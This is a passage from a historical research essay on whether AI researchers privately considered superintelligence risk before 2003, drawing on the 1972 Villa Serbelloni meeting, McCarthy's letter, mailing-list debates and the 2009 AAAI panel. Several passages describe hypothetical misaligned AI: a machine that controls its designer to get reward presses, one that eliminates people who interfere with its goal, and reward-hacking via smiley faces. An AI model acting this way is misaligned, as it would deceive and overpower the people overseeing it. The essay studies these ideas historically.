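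The larger problem is that he chose the researchers because they were concerned. If 300 researchers met his standard of eminence, he could have compiled the same list of twelve whether 4 per cent of them were worried or 90 per cent. The list would show only that at least 4 per cent were worried. A commenter on the post raised a related doubt, that people who believe in superintelligence are more likely to go into AI, just as believers in life on Mars may be drawn to astrophysics. The sceptical articles had the same fault, since a few quotations from Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, two leading machine learning researchers, could not show that the field was unworried.

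Alexander did not claim that most researchers had thought the matter through. He saw less evidence than he would have liked that those with opinions understood how quickly events might get out of hand. He cited an expert who dismissed the danger by arguing that smart computers won't create their own goals. That argument does not address the paperclip story, in which a person gives the computer its goal.

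In the post, Russell reported from conversations with colleagues that senior people who had "never publicly evinced any concern before" were privately thinking that the field needed to take the risk very seriously. By his account, readers could not have learned of this concern from their published work. Russell had spoken to these people himself, but he didn't name them or say how many there were, and he was trying to win support for the cause. The conversations also took place in the 2010s.

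## What did AI researchers discuss in private in 1972?

In June 1972, ten men met for five days at Villa Serbelloni, a conference centre on Lake Como in Italy, to discuss the threats that intelligent machines might pose to humanity. Nine of them came from AI research or related industries. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from the files of the Rockefeller Foundation, which funded it, and the papers of its organiser, the Edinburgh researcher Donald Michie. Because these records include names and dates, the meeting is much firmer evidence that AI researchers considered risks they hardly wrote about than Russell's account of privately worried colleagues, whom he did not name.

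### How the meeting came about

Michie broke codes alongside I. J. Good during the war, became a geneticist, and then co-founded Edinburgh's Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception. ("Machine intelligence" was his group's term for AI.) He began corresponding with the Rockefeller Foundation in August 1970. In April 1971 he promised to address "some very startling social repercussions", and listed unemployment, damage to people's image of their own intellect, and military dangers.

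At that stage he planned to call the meeting "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker", but it was held as "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research". Powell thinks the change mattered because participants could now make forecasts and consider benefits as well as harms, without having to ask what researchers ought to do.

Michie mostly invited people he knew. The list included John McCarthy, who had organised the 1956 Dartmouth meeting; Cordell Green of Stanford; Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto; and researchers from IBM and Mitsubishi Electric. The only layman was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland. The villa's director, William Olson, wrote afterwards that the group had badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

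The psychologist Jean Hayes Michie attended the conference. Her husband, Michie, insisted that she was a genuine member, but Olson counted her among the wives and Green left her out of his outline of the discussion. Even the unpublished records don't show what she contributed.

The reading included Good's paper on the ultraintelligent machine, so anyone who did it had at least heard of the intelligence explosion. It also included papers by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, on how computers change people's view of themselves, and the psychologist Richard Gregory, on how inventions cause harm in unexpected ways. Gregory gave the example of the horse-drawn bus, which led builders to put poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, where people fell ill. Michie did not include Wiener's 1960 paper on badly stated objectives.

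### The questionnaire and the list of risks

Michie gave the participants the same questionnaire on the first and last days, presumably to see whether the discussion changed anyone's mind. He asked when machines would approximate the intelligence of human adults, on a scale from five to fifty years, and whether human intellectual and cultural life would then improve, wither or stay the same. He also asked whether the "risk of an ultimate 'take-over'" was significant. Everyone at the villa was therefore asked directly about machine takeover, though they may not have thought hard about it. Michie later put the same questions to 67 computer scientists.

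Green's unpublished outline listed specific dangers, some of which resemble the risks of superintelligence. The group worried that people might lose control of systems too complex to understand, and that autonomous networks running a city might disregard human values. Other dangers were political, since machine intelligence might help "political megalomaniacs" or give democratic governments new means of persuasion and coercion. The group could not agree on whether it would be good or bad for people to merge with intelligent systems into "mixed societies".

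Michie described the meeting in three paragraphs at the end of *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, a six-page article published in *Nature* in February 1973 (Michie, 1973). Comparing this account with the private documents gives a rare item-by-item view of what reached print.

| Matter raised in 1972 | Private document | In Michie's *Nature* article? |
|---|---|---|
| Losing control of systems nobody understands | Green's outline | Yes |
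| Machine takeover | Questionnaire | Yes, as a poll result |
| Losing freedom as machines take decisions | Green's outline | In part, as dependence on machines |
| City networks that disregard human values | Green's outline | The networks, but not the values |
| Help for political megalomaniacs | Green's outline | No |
| Tyranny by democratic governments | Green's outline | No |
| Cut-throat international competition | Green's outline | No |
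| A machine that controls its designer to get its reward | McCarthy's letter | No |

Michie's account in *Nature* left out the political dangers and the political remedies. Green had noted that governments might monitor and control access to large databases. Michie mentioned only auditing procedures for programs, research on programs that understand other programs, and programs to teach users about intelligent systems. He did still report that a group of experts had met and feared a loss of control.

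The group's joint conclusion was more cautious than either document. Its signatories agreed that computing and automation were having "increasingly important social consequences", but said that machine intelligence needed more time to develop to any significant degree. They did not commit to further work.

### McCarthy's letter

In a letter of 21 April 1972, McCarthy told Michie what position he would take at the meeting. The letter has eleven numbered points and is the document most directly relevant to the later dispute.

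The first three points concern what is possible. McCarthy thought people could probably write programs more intelligent than humans in every way (1). He did not know when this would happen, because the field had yet to make some fundamental discoveries and might need a stroke of genius like Newton's or Einstein's. He thought it could take five years or five hundred (2). He did not expect robots and people to live as equal partners, because a machine as intelligent as a person would become much more intelligent "with just the next generation computer" (3). This route to superintelligence is simpler than Good's, because it needs only ordinary progress in computer hardware.

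He then rejected two fears that he associated with science fiction. He thought machines were unlikely to develop human goals such as freedom or power, because programmers would have to deliberately copy the complexity of human motivation. He considered it easier and better to program machines to tell people how to achieve goals subject to constraints (4). He also thought that people could devise adequate safeguards, though he didn't describe any, and that AI would help them understand the consequences of different policies much better than they already did (5).

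McCarthy thought the largest unknown was how people would react. He wondered whether they would still be motivated to do anything if they had full knowledge of the universe and power limited only by physical law (6). He thought much would depend on how they got there. He favoured working out what intelligence is and then programming computers accordingly, which he considered the approach most likely to succeed (7).

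Point 8 describes the alternative, a system that improves itself in ways no human understands. McCarthy wrote that this might be dangerous without precautions. A machine programmed to induce its designer to press a reward button might do so more easily "by controlling him than by catering to his whims". He added that existing efforts of this kind were too primitive to be dangerous.

Some invented figures show how both statements can be true. Suppose a weak machine can get the button pressed 60 times in 100 by pleasing its designer but only 5 times in 100 by manipulating him, so pleasing him is the better plan. A far more capable machine might manage 95 by pleasing him and 99 by controlling him, so controlling him is now the better way to reach the same goal. The designer wanted service but specified button presses, and he sees no difference between the two until the machine is clever enough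 to get the presses without serving him.

Twelve years before Minsky's afterword, McCarthy combined the ideas of a misspecified objective and a machine that could overpower its maker. He did not discuss extinction, but his machine does defeat its maker, unlike Wiener's bottle factory. If private letters counted, McCarthy and Minsky would be the only two academic AI researchers known to have described both parts of the danger before 2000.

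McCarthy then argued that policy on human-level AI could wait. By the time researchers knew how to build it, they would know much more about each policy's effects, and one of the first questions to ask an intelligent system would be how people should use it. He considered whether scientists ought to refuse help from AI, as mountain climbers refuse to land on the summit by helicopter, and answered that humanity had too many urgent problems to give up any method that might help (9). He thought developments based on existing knowledge were much like other advances in productivity and would affect society less than the coming home computer terminal (10). He was therefore "somewhat doubtful" that the conference would be useful and wrote that "we may just waste each other's time" (11).

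Most of this letter can be cited as evidence that the field neglected the risk. McCarthy spent two or three sentences on the reward problem, associated it with an approach he did not favour, and recommended no work on it. His reasons for waiting are also hard to reconcile with the rest of what he wrote. If a machine of human intelligence would need only the next generation of computer to far surpass people, there might be only a few years to make policy after it arrives. A machine that has learned to control its designer would also be a poor source of advice about how to use it. McCarthy would probably have replied that he meant to ask only machines whose workings people understood, but then his case for waiting depends on his preferred approach prevailing.

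Anyone who thinks published papers are a poor guide can cite point 8 alone. In it, a founder of the field clearly described the central mechanism to a colleague and gave a reason for setting it aside. A historian who had only Michie's article in *Nature* would not know that the subject had come up. Powell quotes a sentence from point 5, citing the document as McCarthy's planned speech, but does not discuss the reward button, so even her readers could miss it.

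Under the five meanings, McCarthy had *considered* the risk and *stated* it, and the letter contains no sign that he *worked on* it. It is harder to say whether he *took it seriously*, because he thought the danger was real for a future machine but did not change his plans. He set the risk aside because he judged existing machines "too primitive to be dangerous". That judgement would need repeated checking as machines improved, and he did not suggest who should do this or when.

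### Did they mean it when they said it was too early?

Powell argues that the claim that 1972 was "too early" to speculate was disingenuous. The participants circulated forecasts and drew up a list of dangers, which people do not do if they think speculation is premature. She attributes their reluctance to act to the threat to Michie's funding and to McCarthy's confidence that AI would solve the problems it raised. She leaves the question of how much each factor influenced each participant to further research.

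Her point about speculation is right, but it does not show that anyone was insincere. A researcher can describe a future danger and honestly believe that nobody yet knows enough to prevent it. McCarthy took this position in the letter, where he speculated freely but wanted to postpone policy.

It is unclear whether McCarthy said it was "too early to speculate." Margaret Boden, a historian and philosopher of AI, wrote in a 2016 book that he refused to join the others at Lake Como because he thought it too soon for speculation. Powell corrects her, reporting from the Rockefeller files that McCarthy attended as an expert speaker. But Powell takes the quote from the same page of Boden's book and cites no archival document for it. The story may come from McCarthy's letter to Michie, which expresses doubt about the meeting but does not decline the invitation.

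Powell makes a mistake of her own when she places McCarthy at MIT. He had left for Stanford ten years earlier, and his letter has the heading of Stanford's computer science department. Correcting the mistake does not affect her argument, but it means that nobody at the table came from MIT.

The funding explanation fits Michie better than McCarthy. Britain's Science Research Council had commissioned the mathematician James Lighthill to assess the field, and his report criticised Michie's research in particular and recommended moving money away from building robots. Powell plausibly suggests that this threat led Michie to add benefits to a programme that had originally been all about dangers. She also writes that he knew what the report would do to his funding by the time he set the final agenda, but the dates make that less certain. The report, *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1973),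 is dated July 1972, a month after the meeting, and in February Michie was still writing that Lighthill should "be for us" or "get with it". He knew that a judgement was coming, but he may still have hoped to influence it.

Despite the threat, Michie published the fear of uncontrollable systems and the takeover question in *Nature* in the year Lighthill's report came out. He was therefore probably not trying to hide such worries from his funders.

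McCarthy's laboratory relied on money from the United States defence department, not from Britain, and he defended military funding against campus critics, so he had his own reason to dislike talk of restricting research. Still, in notes written at the end of 1972 to justify that funding, he repeated the range of five to five hundred years and acknowledged that machines with all human abilities would raise "serious problems of what to do with this resource". This is vaguer than his warning about the reward button, but he would have been unlikely to volunteer it if he was concealing his doubts to protect his grant. The simpler reading, that he meant what he wrote to Michie, fits these documents better. His view was also convenient for him, which is a good reason to examine his arguments closely but does not make them insincere.

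### Michie's attempts to continue

Michie told readers of *Nature* that the meeting was an early stage of a study that would last for years, but his colleagues had not agreed to such a study. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study with the same group, although Balfour warned him that there "seemed rather little support" among the other members. He then tried to arrange a second conference on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time he failed to find enough money and participants.

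By then Michie was discussing the subject mainly with Balfour, the banker, and was inviting outsiders such as the Labour politician Shirley Williams and an Oxford historian. He raised it again at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977, and sometime before 1984 he proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh with a section on the social aspects of AI. Powell concludes that Michie could not get his own research community to take a lasting interest.

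These failures are stronger evidence for the charge of neglect than anything said at the villa. Several of the most eminent people in the field had spent five days on the subject, but they showed little interest in returning to it when Michie asked. The failed plans left no proceedings, so anyone judging by publications would also miss the one researcher who kept trying.

### From 1972 to the early 2000s

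The Serbelloni papers show that an eminent AI researcher could consider a version of the disputed risk and tell a colleague about it, yet publish almost nothing on it. A researcher's list of publications is therefore not enough to show that they had never thought about the danger by 2003.

The papers contain very little evidence of how common this was. Even for the ten men at the villa, the number who had considered the reward argument is uncertain. McCarthy had, and Michie had at least received it in a letter, but the other eight may have discussed it over dinner or never heard of it. The group was also unusual among researchers, because Michie had chosen its members and asked them to think about risk.

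The researchers at the villa belonged to a small field that still openly hoped to match human intelligence, so their work naturally raised the question of what would come next. Someone who built junk-mail filters in 2003 had less reason to ask that question at work, but was far more likely to meet it elsewhere, through Bill Joy's essay in *Wired* or the new section in Russell and Norvig's textbook. The 1972 papers can't show which of these changes had the greater effect.

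Comparable letters from 2003 may exist. Powell's study appeared fifty-one years after the meeting it describes, and many AI researchers from 2003 are still working and have not yet left their papers to an archive.

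## What did AI researchers say outside their papers in the early 2000s?

On 6 June 2006, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a long email to Bill Hibbard, the Wisconsin computer scientist whose 2001 article had proposed superintelligent machines that learn to increase human happiness. Yudkowsky had attacked the proposal in a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book Nick Bostrom was editing, and Hibbard had complained. They argued for ten days on public mailing lists, so a dated record survives. In *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) also told Hibbard why the chapter singled him out.

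### Would a superintelligence want smiling faces?

Hibbard proposed that engineers first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build the trained recogniser permanently into a more powerful machine as its source of reward. The powerful machine would learn from these rewards and also learn to predict what would make people happy later.

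Yudkowsky objected that the recogniser might respond to something other than happiness. His draft used a story, possibly a legend, about a neural network that US Army researchers trained to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. A recogniser trained on smiling people might similarly respond to the shape of a smile. Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence rewarded by such a recogniser would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces.

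The day before Yudkowsky's email, Hibbard (2006) had complained in the same thread that he had never proposed using neural networks like the army's. He also argued that a superintelligence would recognise faces better than any person, so tiny drawings would not fool it. Finally, he said that in 2004 he had replaced the fixed recogniser in his design with one that keeps learning and is rewarded when people agree with its judgements.

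Yudkowsky answered the first complaint by saying that the fault was common to learning from examples in general, and that Hibbard had not shown any method that avoided it. He saw no important difference in the 2004 design. He later wrote that a machine that seeks people's agreement might build tiny loudspeakers that play sounds of approval.

Most of the argument was about the second complaint. In his message of 12 June, Yudkowsky distinguished between being able to tell two things apart and classifying them as people would wish. In his example, trainers show a machine three human smiles, marked as good, and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars, marked as bad. The rule "a smiling human" classifies all fifteen correctly, but so does "anything with the shape of a smile". The machine later encounters eighteen new things, including two smiling humans and three smiley faces. The first rule accepts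 only the two humans, while the second also accepts the three smiley faces.

A clever machine can easily see that a smiley face is not a person. But there are 262,144 (2¹⁸) ways to sort eighteen things into good and bad, and nothing in the things themselves shows which way the trainers intended. If the machine has learned a different rule from the one they intended, making it more intelligent will not replace that rule with the intended one.

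Yudkowsky also said the trainers might not notice, because a young machine can't make smiley faces in large numbers and so never does anything that would lead them to correct the rule. By the time it can, a vast number of smiley faces would outweigh the trainers' frowns.

Hibbard was not persuaded. He wrote on 15 June that people agree almost unanimously on what a human is, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify as they do. In a public statement, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to recognise a face.

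Hibbard's charge of contradiction is mistaken, because a machine could know exactly what people mean by a smile and still get its reward from something else. But he was right that Yudkowsky had given an example, not a general proof. People might lead a machine to the right rule by continuing to correct it, but neither man could show how often that would happen.

Hibbard had also considered how a machine might exploit loopholes in a badly stated goal. In a message of 7 June, he proposed that the machine count dead people as maximally unhappy, so that it would have no motive to kill the unhappy, and average happiness over people, so that it could not raise its score simply by changing their number. Yudkowsky dismissed such refinements as rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*.

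### Why Yudkowsky criticised Hibbard by name

Yudkowsky told Hibbard that he could have criticised "any number of AI researchers who've made similar mistakes". The book's editors had asked him to quote specific people who held the views he criticised. In most cases he felt he couldn't, because people had made the arguments in conversation or on mailing lists, and nobody expects an email written in thirty minutes to meet the standard of a journal paper. He quoted Hibbard because Hibbard had published his idea.

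This is direct evidence that publications recorded only some of the researchers who had such proposals. A historian working from the chapter's references would find one, but Yudkowsky knew of others. He mentioned them in passing, to explain himself to an offended colleague, and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. His search also shows how little there was to cite. He described Hibbard's article as coming from a peer-reviewed AI journal, but it had appeared in a computer graphics society's newsletter.

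However, Yudkowsky said only "any number", without giving a figure, and named none of the others. He was describing people whose ideas about machine goals had reached him, and most AI researchers had no contact with him. It is also unclear how much of the risk the people he described had considered. They had thought about how to give a powerful machine good goals, but by his account they had not seen how their own answers could go wrong.

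### On the mailing lists

Much of this discussion took place on three mailing lists: Extropians, SL4 and a list for people interested in building AGI. Their archives show a few AI researchers discussing the risk more frankly than they did in print.

Marvin Minsky reportedly said that an AI asked to solve the Goldbach conjecture, a problem about prime numbers, might wipe everyone out to stop them interfering with its work. The remark survives only in a paraphrase by Yudkowsky, in his message *Re: 'friendly AI' research* to the Extropians list on 24 October 2000. Minsky had heard Yudkowsky speak on Friendly AI at a gathering of supporters of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology.

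The example Yudkowsky attributed to Minsky has the main parts of Bostrom's paperclip example, including the machine's reason to remove its overseers, and predates it by about three years. Yudkowsky may have misquoted Minsky, but Minsky had published similar ideas in 1984, and Russell and Norvig later repeated a version of his example in their textbook. Yudkowsky thought Minsky had not "gotten very far" and complained that Minsky did not seem to want to discuss the matter with anyone.

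The Australian writer Damien Broderick doubted that mainstream AI researchers would care about Friendly AI. He expected them to think it premature, like fitting a horse-drawn buggy with a windscreen that could survive the sound barrier, though he did not share this view. Yudkowsky replied the next day that he would worry once somebody built a self-improving horse and buggy. Neither man was a working AI researcher, so the exchange shows only what outsiders expected researchers to think.

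In January 2001, Ben Goertzel, then at Webmind, argued that AIs might become indifferent to humans even if their makers programmed them to be friendly. He thought they would come to find one another more interesting than people, and that they would compete for computing power, with the more motivated ones more likely to survive. His web archive, *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather* (Goertzel, 2001), includes the messages in which he made these arguments.

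Goertzel based part of this on his experiments with genetic algorithms, which improve solutions by repeatedly copying, varying and selecting them. He had found that the starting point made little difference after many generations, because the population drifted towards whichever stable outcome the widest range of starting points led to. If indifference was such an outcome, friendly AIs would eventually have indifferent descendants, with friendliness to humans perhaps "number 5,347 on their priority list".

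Yudkowsky replied that a friendly AI would foresee this and would not make copies that might lose its friendliness. Goertzel accepted that the first AIs able to copy themselves would probably take such care, but he doubted that the ninety-ninth generation would. He had clearly considered and stated a route to human irrelevance. It is less clear whether he took it seriously as a harm, since he had written a few days earlier that he did not see being human as a virtue in itself.

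Ben Goertzel published a web essay in 2002 about which values would survive as an AI repeatedly modified itself. Around March of that year, he posted a draft section on Friendly AI to the SL4 mailing list, in a message titled *Novamente goal system*. The section was for a book about his next system, which had a goal called MaximizeFriendliness. He told the list that he had just typed the section.

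In early 2003, Yudkowsky pressed Goertzel on the AGI list to work out a theory of machine morality before going further. Without one, Yudkowsky argued, a project could seem to be going well until the machine became superintelligent and destroyed humanity as a side effect. Goertzel answered that this could clearly happen, but that he had read nothing that gave even a rough estimate of its probability. He expected to learn more from experiments than from theory. He also said he had no time that week to think hard about Yudkowsky's example, because he had to leave for a funding meeting and then finish a paper on gene networks.

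In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) told the SL4 and AGI mailing lists that unsafe AI was "a sure thing" unless a broad political movement brought it under democratic control. But in his message of 26 May, he added that real machine intelligence was decades away, and that regulating research before a breakthrough would do more harm than good.

The smiley-face argument also began here, three years before the chapter. On 29 May 2003, Yudkowsky objected that "quintillions" of tiny mannequins could satisfy a machine that valued the outward signs of happiness. Hibbard answered the next day that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

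Very few people took part in these exchanges. Yudkowsky appears in all of them, usually opposite Goertzel or Hibbard. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, also wrote to the AGI list in early 2003, but his surviving message is about how to test a theoretical design, not its dangers. Some participants worked in other fields. Hibbard worked mainly on visualising scientific data, and Durant Schoon (2003), who joined the debate with him, wrote from an address at the film-effects company Industrial Light & Magic.

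The archives show only who posted, so researchers may have read the debate without posting. The regular writers expected machines to surpass humans, and several wanted to build such machines. According to Hibbard, most SL4 members also opposed regulation of AI, so we can't assume the participants were typical even of people who worried about AI.

### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. He chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell.

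AAAI lists 25 members, including the two chairs. They included Tom Mitchell, who had written a standard textbook on machine learning; Sebastian Thrun, whose driverless car had won a desert race in 2005; Andrew Ng; and Oren Etzioni, co-author of the 1994 paper on safe software agents. David McAllester, whom Alexander later listed as a concerned researcher, led the group that discussed pace and control. Yudkowsky, Goertzel, Hutter, Omohundro, Russell and Norvig were not members.

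AAAI asked the panel to review fears that humans might lose control of intelligent machines, and named Good and Vinge in its instructions. The members divided into three groups, one on long-term concerns, one on nearer problems such as privacy and criminal use, and one on ethics and law. After several months of emails and phone calls, they met at Asilomar in California on 21 and 22 February 2009. AAAI's photograph of the meeting shows 19 of them.

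The chairs had chosen Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA. They limited the comparison because the biologists had faced an urgent problem and had recently suspended some experiments, while AI researchers said openly that they found their field's progress a little disappointing.

The interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), describes "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The panel still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. Some members also wanted researchers to define an intelligence explosion more precisely, so that they could assess through technical work how likely and how risky its different versions were. The panel's first group suggested telling the public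 that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

This is good evidence that leading researchers had considered the intelligence explosion by 2009 and that, as a group, they thought it improbable. But the report does not give their reasons or the number who disagreed. It attributes the fear of losing control to lay people, futurists and science fiction, and never describes a machine that pursues a badly stated goal, although Omohundro had presented his argument a year before. We therefore can't tell whether the panel considered and rejected the paperclip problem or didn't discuss it.

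Horvitz and Selman wrote in the report that a final version was still to come. In 2012 Springer reprinted the report, still titled *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, in a collection on the singularity (Horvitz and Selman, 2012).

The panel also provides little evidence of what its members had thought in 2003. They took up the subject because the president of their association asked them to. Some of them believed that non-experts saw it as urgent at the time. In a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the panel had felt no great urgency, because the warnings came from outside AI and seemed alarmist. About five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines had finally begun to see and hear.

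### What people remember

Selman's memory matches a report he signed at the time. Most people who now describe what they thought in the early 2000s have no such record to check their memories against, which matters because people misremember their own forecasts.

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth demonstrated this with President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Before the visits, they asked students in Israel to estimate the probability of outcomes such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Afterwards, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their estimates. For events the students believed had happened, the remembered probabilities were generally higher than the original ones. For events they believed had not happened, the remembered probabilities were lower, though this effect was weaker. Psychologists call this tendency hindsight bias.

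The students were recalling numbers they had written down weeks or months before. An AI researcher interviewed in 2023 about 2003 is recalling something vaguer, after twenty years in which AI has changed enormously. Researchers who now fear superintelligence may therefore remember worrying about it earlier than they did. Those who still think the fear is misplaced may remember examining an argument they had ignored.

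Goertzel's recollections are the easiest to check against records from the time. In 2025, replying to a new book by Yudkowsky and a colleague, he recalled that Yudkowsky had visited Webmind in 2000 to warn him about the danger of building AGI. The Extropians message of October 2000 confirms that the two were already discussing Friendly AI, and Goertzel's messages show what he thought three months later. His views have been fairly steady. In his 2010 post, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he conceded that the argument for near-certain catastrophe makes sense if one accepts its premises, but he did not accept them.

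Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that around 2001, after reading a book by Ray Kurzweil, he came to expect AGI by about 2028. The record of his interest in the subject starts seven years later, with his dissertation, *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008). A talk he gave in London on 31 October 2009 shows that he was worried.

*Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009), David Wood's report on the talk two days later, describes the last slide. Legg expected that by the early 2020s many groups would be working on AGI modelled on the brain, some of them would gain access to the largest supercomputers, and there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI. This warning was not made in hindsight, but it does not confirm what Legg believed in 2001.

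Russell included a section on risks in his 2003 textbook. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he described speaking publicly about the danger in 2013, and he has campaigned on it since. The subject is now routine for AAAI. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) lists Russell and Horvitz as speakers in a discussion of AGI, the first in a series of video panels on the association's new report.

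Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern deep learning, have described their earlier views publicly since 2023. When Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he had thought machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further. A 2015 *New Yorker* article supports his account, quoting him as expecting such machines no sooner than 2070. Bengio has said that he had heard the arguments about AI risk for years without taking them to heart, and that ChatGPT changed his mind.

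| Witness | What the witness later said | Dated record from 2000 to 2006? | Earliest record discussed here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel | Heard the warning in 2000 | Yes, in detail | Messages of January 2001 |
| Russell | Spoke publicly about the danger in 2013 | Yes, but brief | Textbook of 2003 |
| Legg | Expected AGI from about 2001 | Yes, but not on the risk | Message of early 2003 |
| Selman | Felt no urgency in 2008 and 2009 | No | Panel report of 2009 |
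| Hinton | Thought it was decades away | No | Interview of 2015 |
| Bengio | Did not take it to heart until 2023 | No | Emails of about 2015 |

Hinton and Bengio, who are now worried about AI, say that they did not worry sooner. Neither had an early warning to point to, but their accounts are still fairly credible, because hindsight bias would lead them to remember worrying earlier than they did. They may have a reason other than accuracy to say so, since a convert can be more persuasive than someone who always believed, but eminent scientists would find it embarrassing to admit that they overlooked a danger in their own work.

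The emails behind Bengio's entry come from a former student who joined his group at the University of Montreal in 2013 and published an account of those years in about 2026. The student had expected the experts either to have good reasons not to worry or to look forward to machines replacing humanity. He found a few who looked forward to it, but most had not thought about the issue. His memory of a conversation in a bar can't be checked, but he reproduced a message he had sent to the group's mailing list. He reported that it led to 66 replies, 11 of them from Bengio, who was playing down the danger at the time.

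An account closer to the period comes from Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), a conversation about the Singularity Institute's work that GiveWell recorded. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, said that the AI developers he had talked to "aren't necessarily aware of these issues". He also quoted Moshe Looks, a Google researcher who had urged developers to listen to Yudkowsky even if it annoyed them to admit that he was right. Tallinn supported the institute, and he did not say how many developers he had asked.

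## Why does published research leave out much of what researchers have considered?

Suppose a speech-recognition researcher in 2003 reads about the paperclip machine and spends an evening wondering whether the argument works. The thought will go unpublished if nobody pays for the time to develop it, if no method can turn it into a result, or if no journal or conference accepts the topic. It will also go unpublished if the researcher doesn't want colleagues to associate it with their name, or thinks it is too obvious or too early to say.

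Sociologists and economists have studied what published research leaves out, mostly in medicine, psychology and the social sciences. Some of their findings concern studies that were finished but never published, and others concern questions that nobody studied. The sociologist David Hess calls part of the second group "undone science", meaning research that institutions neglect although it would benefit people with less power. AI risk in the early 2000s belongs almost entirely in the second group, since no one suggests that AI laboratories had finished experiments on superintelligence and left them unpublished.

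Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011) point out in *Forbidden Knowledge* that some questions go unstudied because nobody has conceived of them. In the published record, a question that researchers considered and dropped looks the same as one that never occurred to them. The studies can therefore explain how a thought about AI risk would have gone unpublished, but they can't show that anyone had the thought.

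### Who would have paid for the time?

Researchers rarely move far from what they already study, and getting them to do so takes a lot of money. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much, using competitions at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States. In each competition, the NIH set aside about $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers measured how close each scientist's earlier work was to the topic and looked at who applied. Scientists whose work is far from a topic have to change more to compete, so the size of the prize that attracts them indicates how much money makes the change worthwhile to them.

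Myers estimated in *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) that it would cost roughly $4 million to change a scientist's research by 30 per cent, more than the NIH awards under any of its common types of grant. Closeness to the topic mattered much more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the closest 1 per cent had about a hundred times as much effect on a scientist's decision to apply as being at the 80th percentile.

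These findings are relevant to AI risk because they concern questions that researchers did not pursue. The dollar figure does not apply to AI research, because a medical laboratory has staff, animals and equipment suited to one line of work, while a theorist in computer science mainly needs time. Even so, a speech-recognition researcher who wanted to study machine goals in 2003 would have had to give up an area of expertise, with no $2 million competition to compensate for the loss.

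Even very successful scientists say that funding constraints keep them from the questions they would choose. Fast Grants, a programme that quickly funded COVID-19 research, surveyed its recipients. Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021) reports that 78 per cent would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints, and that 57 per cent spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications. About 80 people answered, and what researchers say they would do is weaker evidence than what Myers observed them doing. But the answers suggest that researchers normally leave some questions unpursued, and that a taboo isn't needed to explain why.

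In the United States, much of the money for academic AI around 2000 came from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and from DARPA, the research agency of the defence department. DARPA wanted useful systems, such as programs that translate speech or vehicles that drive themselves. In 2003 it also started funding a broader project, CALO, an office assistant that was supposed to learn its user's habits and handle email, meetings and documents. But researchers on CALO had to deliver an assistant, and that didn't require them to ask what a machine far more capable than its user might do.

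The NSF let researchers propose their own topics. From 1997 its reviewers judged every proposal on its intellectual merit and its broader impacts. For broader impacts, they considered how the work might benefit society, but applicants had no corresponding place to describe its dangers. Researchers proposing to make superintelligent machines safe could have claimed a large benefit, but this would have convinced only reviewers who thought such machines were possible.

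Looking for funding can also keep researchers from thinking a question through. In early 2003, Goertzel put off thinking about Yudkowsky's example because he had a funding meeting to attend. He was more interested in the subject than almost anyone else in AI, and a researcher with only a mild interest would have given it up sooner.

### Results that nobody writes up

The best-measured loss occurs when researchers complete a study but do not publish it. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, followed 221 survey experiments that researchers conducted through a single programme between 2002 and 2012. The programme had reviewed every proposal in advance and required samples large enough to detect an effect, so the three political scientists could count the unpublished studies, which is usually impossible, and knew that these studies had not been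 badly planned.

In 22 per cent of the studies, most of the hypotheses failed. Only 20 per cent of these null results were published, compared with about 60 per cent of the strong results. The gap arose mainly because researchers wrote up only 35 per cent of the null results, but about 95 per cent of the strong ones. Once written up, null and strong results were published at similar rates, 57 per cent (20 ÷ 35) and about 63 per cent (60 ÷ 95), so journal editors' decisions explain little of the gap.

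Franco and colleagues also had detailed emails from 26 researchers who had not written up their null results. Fifteen had given up because they thought null results had no chance of publication, even when they found the results interesting. Nine had turned to other projects. The other two eventually published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

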